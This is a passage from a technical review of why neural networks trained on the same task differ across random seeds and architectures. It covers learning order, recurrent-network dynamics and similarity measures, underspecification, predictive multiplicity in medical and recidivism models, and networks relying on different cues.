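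The correlation was 0.99 between the scores from two separate groups of ResNet-50 networks, 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, even though AlexNet's final error rate was 45% and ResNet-50's was 24%. Hacohen and colleagues also compared ResNet-50 and AlexNet at stages when they were equally accurate, and found that they classified mostly the same images correctly. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, then learned others.

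The shared learning order depends on both the networks and the data. To check whether some images are simply easier for any learning method, the researchers trained AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, on CIFAR-10. Its learning order had a correlation of only 0.35 with that of neural networks. Neural networks did not share an order when they learned random labels or artificial images of coloured stripe patterns, although they learned the stripe patterns successfully.

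This can be reconciled with the differences between architectures in the previous experiments. First, Hacohen and colleagues mainly compared convolutional networks, which also drew similar boundaries in Somepalli and colleagues' study. Second, the correlations compare averages over groups. If half the networks in each group get an image right at some stage, the image has the same score in both groups, but in half of the pairs made by taking one network from each group, one network is right and the other is wrong. Such images were fairly rare, because at most stages nearly all copies of an architecture were right about an image or nearly all were wrong.

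How similar two architectures appear depends mostly on the inputs used to compare them. Learning order is measured on real photographs, and the boundary score on blends of them. Hacohen and colleagues found that even copies of ResNet-50 agreed less as the inputs became less like the training data. They agreed most on ImageNet's test images and least on random pixels. Two architectures can therefore learn the same photographs in the same order but classify blends of them differently, just as the two families of exclusive-or networks differ at the centre of the square.

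Somepalli and colleagues say that ResNet-18 and the vision Transformer draw very different boundaries but make similar predictions on test data. The claim of similar predictions doesn't fit their accuracy figures well, since classifiers with 95.3% and 75.5% accuracy must disagree on at least 19.8% of test images. Hacohen and colleagues describe a pattern in which the weaker network learns part of what the stronger one learns, which is a better guide to how such a pair would behave.

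### Smooth and sharp activation functions

The activation function can change how much individual predictions depend on chance. Snapp and Shamir tested this with the same artificial data and pairs of models that they used to study starting weights and shuffling. They measured the relative difference, which is the gap between two models' predicted probabilities divided by the true probability. If the true probability is 0.2 and the models predict 0.202 and 0.198, the relative difference is 0.02.

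The smallest models had one hidden unit. With minimal shuffling, two of these models differed by roughly 10⁻⁷ with no activation function and the same starting weights, by about 10⁻⁴ with no activation function and different starting weights, and by about 10⁻², or 1%, with a ReLU and different starting weights.

The sign of the outgoing weight helps to explain the gap. Without an activation function, reversing the signs of both the incoming and outgoing weights leaves the function the same, as with (2, 2) and (−2, −2) in the two-weight network. Some pairs of models did end with opposite signs. With a ReLU, the two signs give different functions, because a unit with a positive outgoing weight can only raise the score from the output bias and a unit with a negative one can only lower it.

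A smooth activation function removes the sharp corner of the ReLU. One example is SmeLU, which has a setting β for the width of the smooth part:

- 0 if x is below −β
- (x + β)²/(4β) if x is between −β and β
- x if x is above β

The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, while the slope of SmeLU rises steadily from 0 to 1 between −β and β. Swish, another smooth function, multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the input.

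The fairest comparison used networks with hidden layers of 1,024 and 512 units and labels that depended on pairs of inputs. With well-chosen settings, SmeLU and Swish gave smaller prediction differences than ReLU at a comparable loss, so the improvement didn't come from a better fit. The improvement shrank as the researchers shuffled the training data more heavily, and eventually disappeared. Snapp and Shamir argue that a smooth function leaves fewer separate minima, but that two runs can still reach different ones if the data is shuffled enough. Both models in each pair had the same starting weights, so this experiment doesn't show how much a smooth activation would reduce prediction differences between models with different random starts.

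### The Clock and Pizza algorithms

Changing one part of an architecture can change how a network reaches the same answers. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small Transformers on addition modulo 59, a version of the task in which weight decay can bring about grokking. They varied the attention mechanism, which combines information from different positions in proportions that depend on the inputs. Because attention multiplies the information by these proportions, a network can use it to multiply one quantity computed from the inputs by another. In some networks, they fixed the proportions so that attention could only add.

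Addition on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1, illustrates the two algorithms. Both place the numbers on a circle, with 10 at 300° and 3 at 90°.

- **Clock:** add the angles, the method that Nanda and colleagues had found earlier. The total is 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. Adding angles requires multiplication, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
- **Pizza:** find the point midway between the two numbers. It lies inside the circle, in the direction of 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30°. The doubling needs only absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value.

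The Pizza algorithm has a weakness that the Clock algorithm lacks. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8. The totals differ, but the midpoint can't distinguish them. The formulas for the score of a possible answer c show the same problem, with w standing for the angle between consecutive numbers:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
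- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of a circle. A network can compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently. Zhong and colleagues found that a network with fixed attention had an accuracy of 32.8% when reduced to one circle, 91.4% with three circles and 100% with all six. A network with ordinary attention needed only three circles to reach 100%.

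The researchers then mixed the two kinds of attention in varying proportions. One-layer networks with mostly ordinary attention tended towards the Clock algorithm, and those with mostly fixed attention towards the Pizza algorithm. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to tend towards the Clock algorithm. All the networks in this comparison had 100% validation accuracy, but they differed in their hidden activity and in how their confidence varied from pair to pair.

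This account covers only a minority of the runs. In about two thirds of the one-layer networks and around 90% of those with two to four layers, the numbers didn't form circles clean enough to qualify. Zhong and colleagues left these networks' algorithms for later study.

Two papers from 2025 dispute how different the Clock and Pizza networks really are. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, start from the finding that units in the first layer after attention compute approximately

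cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

before the ReLU, where φ and ψ are constants for each unit. If φ and ψ are equal, this can be rewritten as

cos φ × (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ × (sin wa + sin wb)

The two brackets are the same for every unit with the same w, so the activity of the whole group depends on two numbers, which are twice the coordinates of the Pizza midpoint. If φ and ψ are unrelated, the group's activity depends on four numbers and forms a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut. Neither case gives the Clock's single circle.

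In both a Clock network and a Pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues, two directions explained more than 99% of the variation in the group of units examined, and the points formed the disc that the Pizza algorithm predicts. A network without attention that added its two inputs also gave the disc, while one that placed them side by side gave the torus. This evidence suggests that whether the architecture adds its inputs or keeps them separate affects the first layer more than whether attention is fixed.

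*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that both kinds of network share a more abstract algorithm. In both, a unit that responds to one number also responds to others at roughly equal intervals, for example about every fourth number. Each group of units narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and several groups together leave only one. The Chinese Remainder Theorem works in a similar way. If a number from 0 to 14 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8.

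Networks whose first layers share a shape can still differ at the output. Zhong and colleagues found that the confidence of their Pizza network depended strongly on the distance between a and b, while that of their Clock network depended on it much less. Whether the two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends partly on how detailed the description of the algorithm is.

### Language models trained from several seeds

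Language models are expensive to train, so most have only one published run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended the Pythia family of Transformers to ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed changed both the starting weights and how the training text was divided into batches.

Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent between seeds, but individual answers weren't. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

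κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement (κ) peaked at about 0.7 after 1,000 training steps, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. If the models spread their answers evenly over four options, chance agreement is 25%, so a κ of 0.5 means two models give the same answer to 62.5% of questions. The early peak may reflect a shared simple strategy, since other researchers have found that language models rely first on word frequency and only later on context. These small models got many questions wrong, which left plenty of room for disagreement. Models of different sizes also differ in more than width, so the results can't isolate the effect of width.

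Van der Wal and colleagues describe the representations as similar across seeds. They trained simple classifiers to read linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from each model's activity, and found that the amount of information and the pace at which it developed were much the same in every run. However, the angles they report compare successive stages of the same run rather than different seeds. This is weaker evidence of similarity than a direct comparison between seeds would be, because two models could develop the same information at the same pace but represent it differently.

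Two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size of 410 million weights, were outliers. Their accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for that size on at least one test, and their training loss had sudden spikes that no other run had. A researcher who had trained only one of these models could have mistaken the effects of an unstable run for a general property of models that size.

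## Recurrent networks trained on the same task

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and feeds its hidden activity back into itself, so its response to an input also depends on earlier inputs. Two such networks can pass through the same patterns of activity but follow different rules for moving from one to the next. Researchers therefore compare these rules, known as the networks' dynamics, as well as the activity. Networks with more similar dynamics don't always behave more similarly on unfamiliar inputs.

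The simplest kind, the vanilla recurrent network, computes

h_t = tanh(W_h h_{t−1} + W_x x_t + b)

where x_t is the input at step t and h_t is the hidden activity, also called the state. The weights are the same at every step.

Comparing hidden activity alone can miss differences in how recurrent networks update their state. For example, of two units with no activation function, the first might add each input to its previous value and the second to half its previous value. If the first receives inputs of 1, 1 and 1, and the second receives 1, 1.5 and 2, both have activity of 1, 2 and 3, so every measure of hidden activity would score them as identical. When the inputs stop, the first stays at 3, while the second falls to 1.5 and then to 0.75.

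### Fixed points

A fixed point is a state h* that the network stays in as long as its input is constant. Near a fixed point, the dynamics are roughly linear:

h_t − h* ≈ J(h_{t−1} − h*)

Here J is a table of how much each unit's next value changes with each unit's current value. Each eigenvalue of J gives the factor by which a small displacement from the fixed point grows or shrinks at each step along a particular direction. If the eigenvalue's size is below 1, the network returns to the fixed point along that direction, and if it is above 1, the network moves away. An eigenvalue of exactly 1 preserves the displacement, so the network can use that direction to store a quantity. A pair of complex eigenvalues makes the state rotate, which produces an oscillation.

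For example, a unit that computes tanh(2h + 3x) has three fixed points when the input x is zero, at about −0.96, 0 and 0.96. A small displacement doubles at each step near 0 but shrinks to about a sixth near the other two. The unit can therefore store one bit. If it is at 0.96, a single input of −1 moves it to −0.80, and it then settles at −0.96. Three separate units like this have 27 fixed points together, eight of them stable.

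*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used fixed points to compare vanilla networks with three gated types, the UGRNN, GRU and LSTM. A gated network computes numbers between 0 and 1, called gates, that control how much of its previous state it keeps. The researchers combined the four architectures with two activation functions, three widths and four L2 penalties, and trained each combination from 30 seeds, which gave 2,880 networks for each of three tasks.

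In the flip-flop task, the network receives occasional pulses of −1 or 1 on three channels and must keep outputting the latest pulse on each. The networks stored the eight possible combinations as eight stable fixed points, with unstable ones between them. To compare these arrangements, the researchers started each network 100 times near each fixed point and recorded which fixed point it moved to. The resulting maps were very similar across architectures. But when the researchers compared hidden activity using SVCCA, it fell into groups by architecture and activation function.

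Another task required the network to add up one of two noisy input streams, chosen by a cue. Keeping a running total requires an eigenvalue close to 1, because with an eigenvalue of 0.9 only about 4% of the first input would remain after 30 steps. Vanilla and gated networks both kept the total this way, but vanilla networks used a single direction with an eigenvalue of about 1, while gated networks spread the total over many.

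The agreement between architectures has limits. In the adding task, the arrangement of fixed points still varied with the activation function. The comparison also required every network to have the same number of fixed points, so the researchers discarded the flip-flop networks with an unusual number, fewer than 10% of the total. The discarded networks may have had the most distinctive solutions.

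In the same study, a trained and an untrained vanilla network could have a higher average canonical correlation on the adding task than two trained networks with different activation functions. A high score can therefore reflect a shared activation function even if one of the networks can't do the task.

### Dynamical similarity analysis

Finding fixed points requires access to the network's update rule. Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Beyond Geometry*, needs only recordings of activity:

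1. Record each network's activity over time.
2. Join the activity at each step to the activity at several earlier steps. A single photograph of a pendulum doesn't show which way it is swinging, but two in a row do.
3. Fit a matrix A that predicts the next of these longer records from the current one. With enough earlier steps, a linear prediction can approximate nonlinear dynamics.
4. Rotate or reflect one network's matrix to bring it as close as possible to the other's, and measure the difference that remains.

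The distance is

d = min over C of ‖A_x − C A_y C⁻¹‖

where C is any rotation or reflection. For the full-memory and half-memory units, the matrices are the single numbers 1 and 0.5, so the distance is 0.5.

Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on 240 flip-flop networks of various architectures. Procrustes distance grouped the networks by architecture, but the DSA distances between them were close to zero, and a classifier given those distances identified the architecture only slightly better than chance. They also compared three kinds of noisy network with different dynamics, choosing the inputs so that the average activity followed the same path in all three. Of the two measures, only DSA separated the three kinds.

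These tests don't show that DSA always detects shared dynamics. Two systems are commonly said to share dynamics if they are conjugate, meaning that a reversible relabelling of states turns one system's rule into the other's. Suppose one unit halves its value at each step and another divides its value by 8. Cubing every state of the first gives the second, so they are conjugate, but their DSA distance is 0.375. The distance is only 0.1 between a unit that keeps all of its value at each step and one that keeps 90%, although the first stores a value indefinitely and the second gradually loses it.

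In *Beyond DSA*, Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) showed that the problem is general. They relabelled the states of a simple system with an increasingly wavy function. This leaves the dynamics the same by this definition, but the DSA distance, adjusted for matrix size, rose from 0 to between 0.5 and 0.8. They also proved that two systems with different dynamics can have exactly matching linear descriptions. Their alternative considers only relabellings of states, but the user has to supply a family of candidate relabellings. In their tests, that family always included the right one.

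*Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) reports that DSA can also fail when its settings are poorly chosen, and that it doesn't distinguish systems that differ only in noise level. *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (2025) proposes learning a smooth mapping that aligns the two update rules directly, instead of fitting a linear model to recorded activity.

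### Solution degeneracy in 3,400 networks

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) used DSA in a study of how training choices affect solution degeneracy, which is how much networks trained on one task to similar error differ in behaviour, activity or weights. They trained 50 vanilla recurrent networks from different seeds in each of 68 conditions, or 3,400 in total.

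| Task | Required output | Training error at which training stopped | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop | The latest pulse on each channel | 0.001 | Trials twice as long |
| Delayed discrimination | Which of two pulses was larger | 0.01 | Delay between pulses twice as long |
| Sine wave | A wave of the requested frequency | 0.05 | Trials twice as long |
| Path integration | Current position, from speed and direction | 0.05 | Trials twice as long |

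Each network trained for three more passes after reaching its target mean squared error, which left small differences in the final error. Within a condition, the standard deviation of the final error was between 1% and 18% of its average, with no steady trend as the researchers changed each factor. The networks are therefore better matched on training error than those in most of the studies of regularisers.

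Huang and colleagues measured degeneracy in three ways:

- **Behaviour:** the standard deviation of the 50 networks' errors on the unfamiliar inputs.
- **Dynamics:** the average DSA distance over all 1,225 pairs of networks.
- **Weights:** the distance between two networks' recurrent weight matrices after reordering the units of one to match the other as closely as possible.

The weight distance is

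d = min over P of ‖W₁ − PᵀW₂P‖

where P is a reordering of the units. To find out how large a DSA distance could arise by chance, they also compared two halves of the recordings from the same network. These distances were about a tenth of those between networks.

They then varied four factors. The table shows how degeneracy changed as each one increased.

| Factor | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs |
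|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | Fell | Rose | Fell |
| Feature learning | Fell | Rose | Rose |
| Width | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| L1 or low-rank penalty | Fell | Fell | Fell |

The researchers made tasks more complex mainly by adding channels, so a flip-flop network had to store up to 32 bits instead of three. In delayed discrimination, they also lengthened the delays during training and added a second output for the size of the difference between the pulses. All of these changes made the networks' dynamics more alike, which supports a conjecture by Cao and Yamins that harder tasks have fewer workable solutions. In a smaller check on GRU networks, adding channels to the sine-wave task had the same effects on dynamics and weights.

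In the usual setup, wider networks tend to change their hidden features less during training, which makes their dynamics less alike. Huang and colleagues therefore scaled the starting weights and step size with width to keep the amount of feature learning roughly constant. Without this correction, the widest networks trained on the three-bit flip-flop task learned fewer features and had less similar dynamics.

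The low-rank penalty works like the L1 penalty but acts on the singular values of the recurrent weight matrix instead of individual weights, so the units influence one another along fewer directions. Both penalties made the dynamics and the errors on unfamiliar inputs more consistent in all four tasks.

### More similar dynamics, less similar behaviour

Feature learning is the extent to which training changes a network's hidden features. A network with little feature learning mostly relies on the random features it started with. Huang and colleagues controlled feature learning by dividing the network's output by a number γ and multiplying the step size by γ. With a larger γ, the hidden activity has to change more to produce the right output.

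Stronger feature learning made the networks' dynamics more similar across seeds, as measured by DSA distance, but made their errors on unfamiliar inputs, such as longer trials, vary more. DSA distances alone could therefore mislead a researcher about how consistently the networks handle longer trials.

Their explanation is that stronger feature learning leads to overfitting. In every task except flip-flop, the average error on unfamiliar inputs and its spread rose together. In a summary with the same title, Huang and Rajan (2026) suggest that these networks become too sensitive to changes in the features they have learned. The experiments don't test this explanation directly.

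Similar dynamics might not lead to similar behaviour for at least two other reasons. First, DSA used activity from training trials, so it couldn't compare the networks' rules in states they reach only on unfamiliar inputs. Second, small differences build up over time. A unit that keeps 99% of its value at each step is almost the same, over one step, as a unit that keeps all of it. But it has only 82% left after 20 steps and 67% after 40, so doubling the training delay from 20 steps to 40 nearly doubles the gap between the two units.

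The behavioural measure is also limited because it compares the sizes of the networks' errors, not their outputs. If every network's error doubles, the standard deviation doubles too, even though the errors differ by the same proportion as before. Some of the increase in standard deviation under stronger feature learning could therefore come from the higher average error. Two networks could also make equally large errors in opposite directions and count as behaving identically. Measuring prediction disagreement, or its equivalent for numerical outputs, would address both problems.

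Huang and colleagues also compared hidden activity using SVCCA distance, which didn't consistently follow the DSA distance as they changed the four factors. They argue that SVCCA treats each moment as a separate sample and so misses how one state leads to the next. This is a plausible reason for the mismatch, but given DSA's limitations, it can't settle which measure better reflects the computation.

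### Weight distance and weight size

The weight results are harder to interpret because the distance between two networks depends on the size of their weights. Halving every weight in both networks halves the distance, even though their patterns of connections differ as much as before. L1 and low-rank penalties shrink weights, so either should reduce the distance even if the patterns don't become more alike.

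Huang and colleagues divide the weight distance by the number of weights when comparing networks of different widths, but they describe no correction for the size of the weights. The lower weight distance under these penalties is therefore not good evidence that the networks reached more similar weights. The dynamics and behaviour better support their claim that the penalties make solutions more alike.

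Dividing by the number of weights also creates a problem for the width result. A network with n units has n² recurrent weights. If each weight in one network typically differs from its counterpart in the other by δ, the distance is about nδ, and dividing by n² leaves δ/n. Widening the network from 64 to 256 units would therefore cut the reported distance to a quarter even if individual weights still differed by δ. Dividing by n would avoid this but wouldn't correct for the size of the weights.

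Weight size could also contribute to the opposite trend. Harder tasks and stronger feature learning moved the weights further from their starting values, which may have made them larger as well as more varied. To check this, researchers could scale every weight matrix to the same overall size before measuring the distance, as they often do with activity before computing Procrustes distance. Any remaining change in weight distance would then reflect the pattern of the weights.

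### Distinct groups of solutions

Networks trained on the same task can fall into separate groups, which an average distance between them doesn't reveal. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, found such groups even in networks with two units. They trained 10,000 of these networks to move from the state (1, 0) to the state (0, 1) in 10 units of time. Some settled near the target, some kept circling past it, and others passed through it and decayed to zero. The loss depended only on the state at time 10, so all three kinds could perform well.

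Turner and colleagues then trained 400 vanilla networks of 20 to 50 units on each of three larger tasks. In one of these, interval reproduction, the network receives a Ready pulse and then a Set pulse 20 to 50 steps later, and must output a Go pulse the same interval after Set. They summarised each network's dynamics as a graph of its possible sequences of inputs and outputs. Four graphs accounted for 93% of the networks.

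The groups responded differently when the interval was outside the training range. In some networks, the Ready pulse starts the state along a path that ends in a Go pulse, and the Set pulse moves it back to an earlier point on that path. If Set comes too late, the network reaches the end of the path and outputs Go before receiving Set. Other networks use a separate path for each interval. In one of these networks, the state keeps circling until Set arrives, and the network gives a second Go pulse if it receives another Set pulse after the first Go.

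Activity during ordinary trials only partly predicted these differences. A classifier that used features of this activity to predict a network's group had a Cohen's κ of 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some errors came from two groups that behaved similarly during the trained intervals and differed only after the Go pulse.

Architecture changed how common each group was. The most common solution among GRU networks didn't occur in any of the 400 vanilla networks, although other solutions appeared in vanilla, GRU and LSTM networks alike.

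These results seem to contradict Maheswaranathan and colleagues' finding that different networks share the same fixed points. Turner and colleagues suggest that the tasks explain the difference. The earlier tasks required a meaningful output at every step, while theirs required one only at the end of a trial, which leaves the network's activity less constrained until then. When they trained networks on the earlier adding task, the networks' responses to unfamiliar inputs still differed, but only in degree. They haven't tested this explanation by changing when a single task requires an output.

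Turner and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both studied networks trained on delayed discrimination. Turner and colleagues found that some networks store the size of the first pulse as a nearly fixed state, while others store it as a repeating cycle. The output of a network that used cycles began to oscillate when the pulses were larger and the delays longer than in training. Huang and colleagues say that networks solve the task with fixed points, and they leave tasks with several distinct kinds of solution to future work. Their networks were larger, so cycles may have been rarer, but the average distances between networks don't show whether any occurred. An average of 0.51, for example, could mean that every pair of networks is 0.51 apart, or that 50 networks form two equal groups, with a distance of 0 within each group and 1 between them.

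## What the differences mean for trusting a trained model

Users usually rely on one trained network, although another random seed would have produced a different one with a similar test score. They need to know whether their network will perform as well outside its tests. Anyone who has worked out how the network reaches its answers also needs to know whether that explanation holds for other networks trained on the same task. These questions need separate evidence, because networks that compute the same function can have different representations.

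### Underspecification

Held-out test data normally come from the same source as the training data, so networks that differ only on other kinds of input get the same test score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that perform equally well on held-out data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the seed. Accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, compared with 2.4 points on pixelated images. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 runs would be about half a point apart on the standard test and 11 points apart on pixelated images.

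Pairs of runs gave different labels to 16% of the standard test images. They disagreed on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. Part of this increase is because the models were less accurate on ObjectNet.

Variation in performance between runs is a different problem from a low average. If every run did equally badly on pixelated images, the cause would be something they share, such as the training data or the architecture. If some runs do much better than others, the training procedure can produce a better solution but doesn't do so reliably.

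Heljakka, Trapp and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Model Multiplicity in Deep Learning*, object to the term "underspecification" because it implies that a full specification is possible. A researcher who notices a failure on pixelated images can add a test for it, but that test doesn't reveal failures nobody has noticed yet.

### Equally accurate models and individual decisions

Statisticians described a similar problem before deep learning. In 2001, Breiman used "Rashomon effect", after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime, for the existence of many models that explain the same data about equally well. In 2020, Marx and colleagues introduced "predictive multiplicity" for the case where such models give conflicting predictions for the same individual. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026), which traces both terms to these origins, studies equally accurate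 forecasting models that predict different paths.

A Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the best. Researchers can't list this whole set for a neural network, so they train a pool of networks and keep those within the tolerance. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls the result an empirical Rashomon set and notes that it includes only solutions that the chosen training procedures can reach. It can therefore show that conflicting solutions exist, but it can't rule out others.

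Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured predictive multiplicity in medical imaging. They trained 50 networks for each of 20 combinations of five image types, including X-rays, breast ultrasounds and blood cells, and four architectures. Within each combination, the networks started from the same pretrained weights except in the last layer, which was randomly initialised each time. Almost all of the 1,000 networks were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best in their group. Networks that did well on the validation images often did worse on the test images, so choosing the one with the highest validation score was close to arbitrary.

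Networks whose accuracies are statistically indistinguishable may still differ in quality. In one such group, accuracy differed by up to 16 percentage points, and a larger test set might have shown that some of the networks really were worse.

Lockfisch and colleagues then counted the images on which the 50 networks didn't all agree. The share ranged from 1.2% for one architecture on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds. This standard is strict, because an image counts as unstable even if only one network differs from the other 49. In that case only 49 of the 1,225 pairs of networks disagree, or 4%, so the 50% figure doesn't mean that a different seed would change the diagnosis for half the patients.

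Larger networks were more stable only when they were also more accurate. On retinal scans, moving from a small to a large version of EfficientNet raised average accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 networks agreed rose by 9.9 percentage points. On X-rays, average accuracy and stability barely changed, but 5.2% of the images switched between stable and unstable. Replacing a model can therefore change which patients get an answer that depends on the random seed, even if the averages stay the same.

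Differences between seeds also affect research that compares methods. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) starts from an earlier estimate that 86% of medical image classification papers had more than a 5% chance of wrongly claiming that a new method beat an old one. That estimate left out variation between seeds, and when it is included, such a claim needs more evidence.

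Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found less severe conflict between models that predicted which prisoners in Catalonia would return to prison for a new crime, using records of 17,542 releases. They derived the lowest average agreement that a set of models could have, and found that similarly accurate models can agree substantially more. Worst-case limits can be very loose. Lei and colleagues' bound, for example, allows two random models with an average error of 30% to disagree on up to 42% of people.

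These were linear scoring models with whole-number weights, not neural networks. Singh and Castillo also required every weight to be zero or positive, so an adverse indicator could never lower the predicted risk. These restrictions leave fewer ways for models to differ and may explain some of the agreement, so the result doesn't contradict the findings on medical images.

### What to do when models conflict

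*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that if equally accurate models strongly disagree about someone, none of them can make a reliable prediction for that person. It proposes using the amount of disagreement to measure individual performance under the European Union's AI Act. The result depends on which models the auditor includes, and the measure misses errors that all the models share. Lockfisch and colleagues found images that all 50 networks misclassified in the same way, and an auditor using this measure would rate those predictions as perfectly reliable.

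Other proposals resolve the conflict between models. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant whom one model rejects but an equally accurate one would accept, which gives the applicant grounds to question the decision. One existing method finds the groups of cases on which two models differ most and moves their predictions closer together. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the models assigns. This can change a model's prediction from reoffending to not reoffending, but never the reverse, so it misses at least as many reoffenders as any single model in the set. An external audit had already criticised the existing Catalan system for missing too many.

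Averaging several networks also makes predictions more consistent. If the differences between runs were independent, the typical gap between two averages of nine networks would be a third of the gap between two single networks. *Anti-Distillation* (Shamir and Coviello, 2020) increases this benefit with a regulariser that penalises correlation between the networks' predictions, so that together they cover more of the possible solutions. However, for a fixed total number of weights, each network has to be smaller, which can reduce accuracy.

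Shamir and Coviello were concerned with systems that keep learning after deployment. A network that predicts clicks helps determine which advertisements people see, then trains on their responses. Two copies that start with small differences will show different advertisements, collect different data and may drift further apart. Averaging reduces the initial differences, so it matters less which copy a company deploys.

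Lockfisch and colleagues combine averaging with abstention, passing a case to a human expert when too few networks agree. This handles cases where the prediction depends on the seed, but the experts still won't see the errors that all the networks share.

### Networks that rely on different cues

Equally accurate networks may disagree because they use different parts of the input. For example, a network could recognise a cow by its shape or by the grass behind it, and a test containing only cows on grass wouldn't show which. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) call two networks mechanistically similar if their predictions are unaffected by the same set of changes to the input.

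To control the available cues, they added a small box of 3 × 3 pixels to CIFAR-10 photographs. The position of the box depended on the label, so a network could classify an image without recognising the object. They trained some networks on images with boxes and others on images without them, then compared them on four versions of the test images:

- with the box in the usual position for the label
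- with no box
- with the box in a random position
- with the usual box but a photograph of something else

A network that relies on the object keeps its accuracy in the third test, while one that relies on the box loses most of it. In the fourth test, the correct answer is defined as the label the box indicates, so a high score means the network is following the box.

The researchers also looked at the loss between the two solutions. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the lists of weights of two networks, the straight path between them is

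θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, for t from 0 to 1

Each point on the path is a network whose loss can be measured. There is a barrier if the loss rises above a straight-line blend of the losses at the two ends. Lubana and colleagues first reordered the hidden units of one network to match the other, because the arbitrary order could create a barrier by itself. The straight path between networks that used the box and networks that used the object had a barrier, but a curved path of low loss also connected them. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if a barrier remains on the straight path after accounting for symmetries such as the order of hidden units, the networks must use different mechanisms.

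The reverse doesn't hold, as Lubana and colleagues acknowledge, so the absence of a barrier between two networks is not evidence that they rely on the same cue. In the exclusive-or network with four hidden units, for example, a straight path of constant loss connects two formulas that give different answers at the centre of the square.

Further training on clean data may not remove a network's reliance on a cue. In one experiment, 60% of the original training images had a box that indicated a label. The researchers then trained the network further on 2,500 images without boxes, using three methods. The figures are test accuracies. For random images, accuracy is the share that the network assigns the label indicated by the box.

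| Further training | No box | Usual box | Random box | Random image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Last layer only | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Connectivity-based | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.75% |

After ordinary training of all its weights, the network could recognise objects in images without a box, but when a box was present, its predictions mostly followed the box. The connectivity-based method adds two terms to the loss. One pushes the new weights away from the old ones until there is a barrier between them, and the other makes the average representation of each class the same with and without boxes. The box had little effect on the resulting network's predictions. On a test using only images without boxes, this network would have scored slightly below the one that still depended on them.

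The two kinds of network in the first comparison were trained on different data, so the experiment doesn't show how often changing only the seed leads a network to rely on a different cue. Lubana and colleagues cite work by Juneja and colleagues on language tasks, which also found that networks separated by a barrier relied on different features of the input. The exclusive-or networks show that changing only the seed can be enough in a very small network.

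### Representational multiplicity

Heljakka and colleagues distinguish predictive multiplicity from representational multiplicity, which is variation in the hidden activity of equally accurate networks. They measure predictive multiplicity by how much the predictions for an input vary between runs, and representational multiplicity by how low the SVCCA similarity is between runs.

In one study, researchers trained small image networks on four datasets, including MNIST and a nine-class version of CIFAR-10. They tried seven step sizes and seven batch sizes with ten seeds each, for a total of 140 runs per dataset, and stopped every run at an accuracy that all the settings could reach. Smaller steps led to more similar hidden activity and more consistent predictions. Across the step sizes, the correlation between SVCCA similarity and the variation in predictions on flipped, pixelated or recoloured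 images ranged from −0.93 to −0.99.

The link was weaker across batch sizes, where the correlations ranged from −0.87 to 0.22. When CKA was used instead of SVCCA, there was no correlation with the variation in predictions. Even the strong correlations come from changing a setting that affects both activity and predictions, so they don't show that one causes the other. Among networks trained with the same settings, the relationship could be much weaker, as it was for the image networks that Ding and colleagues tested on corrupted pictures.

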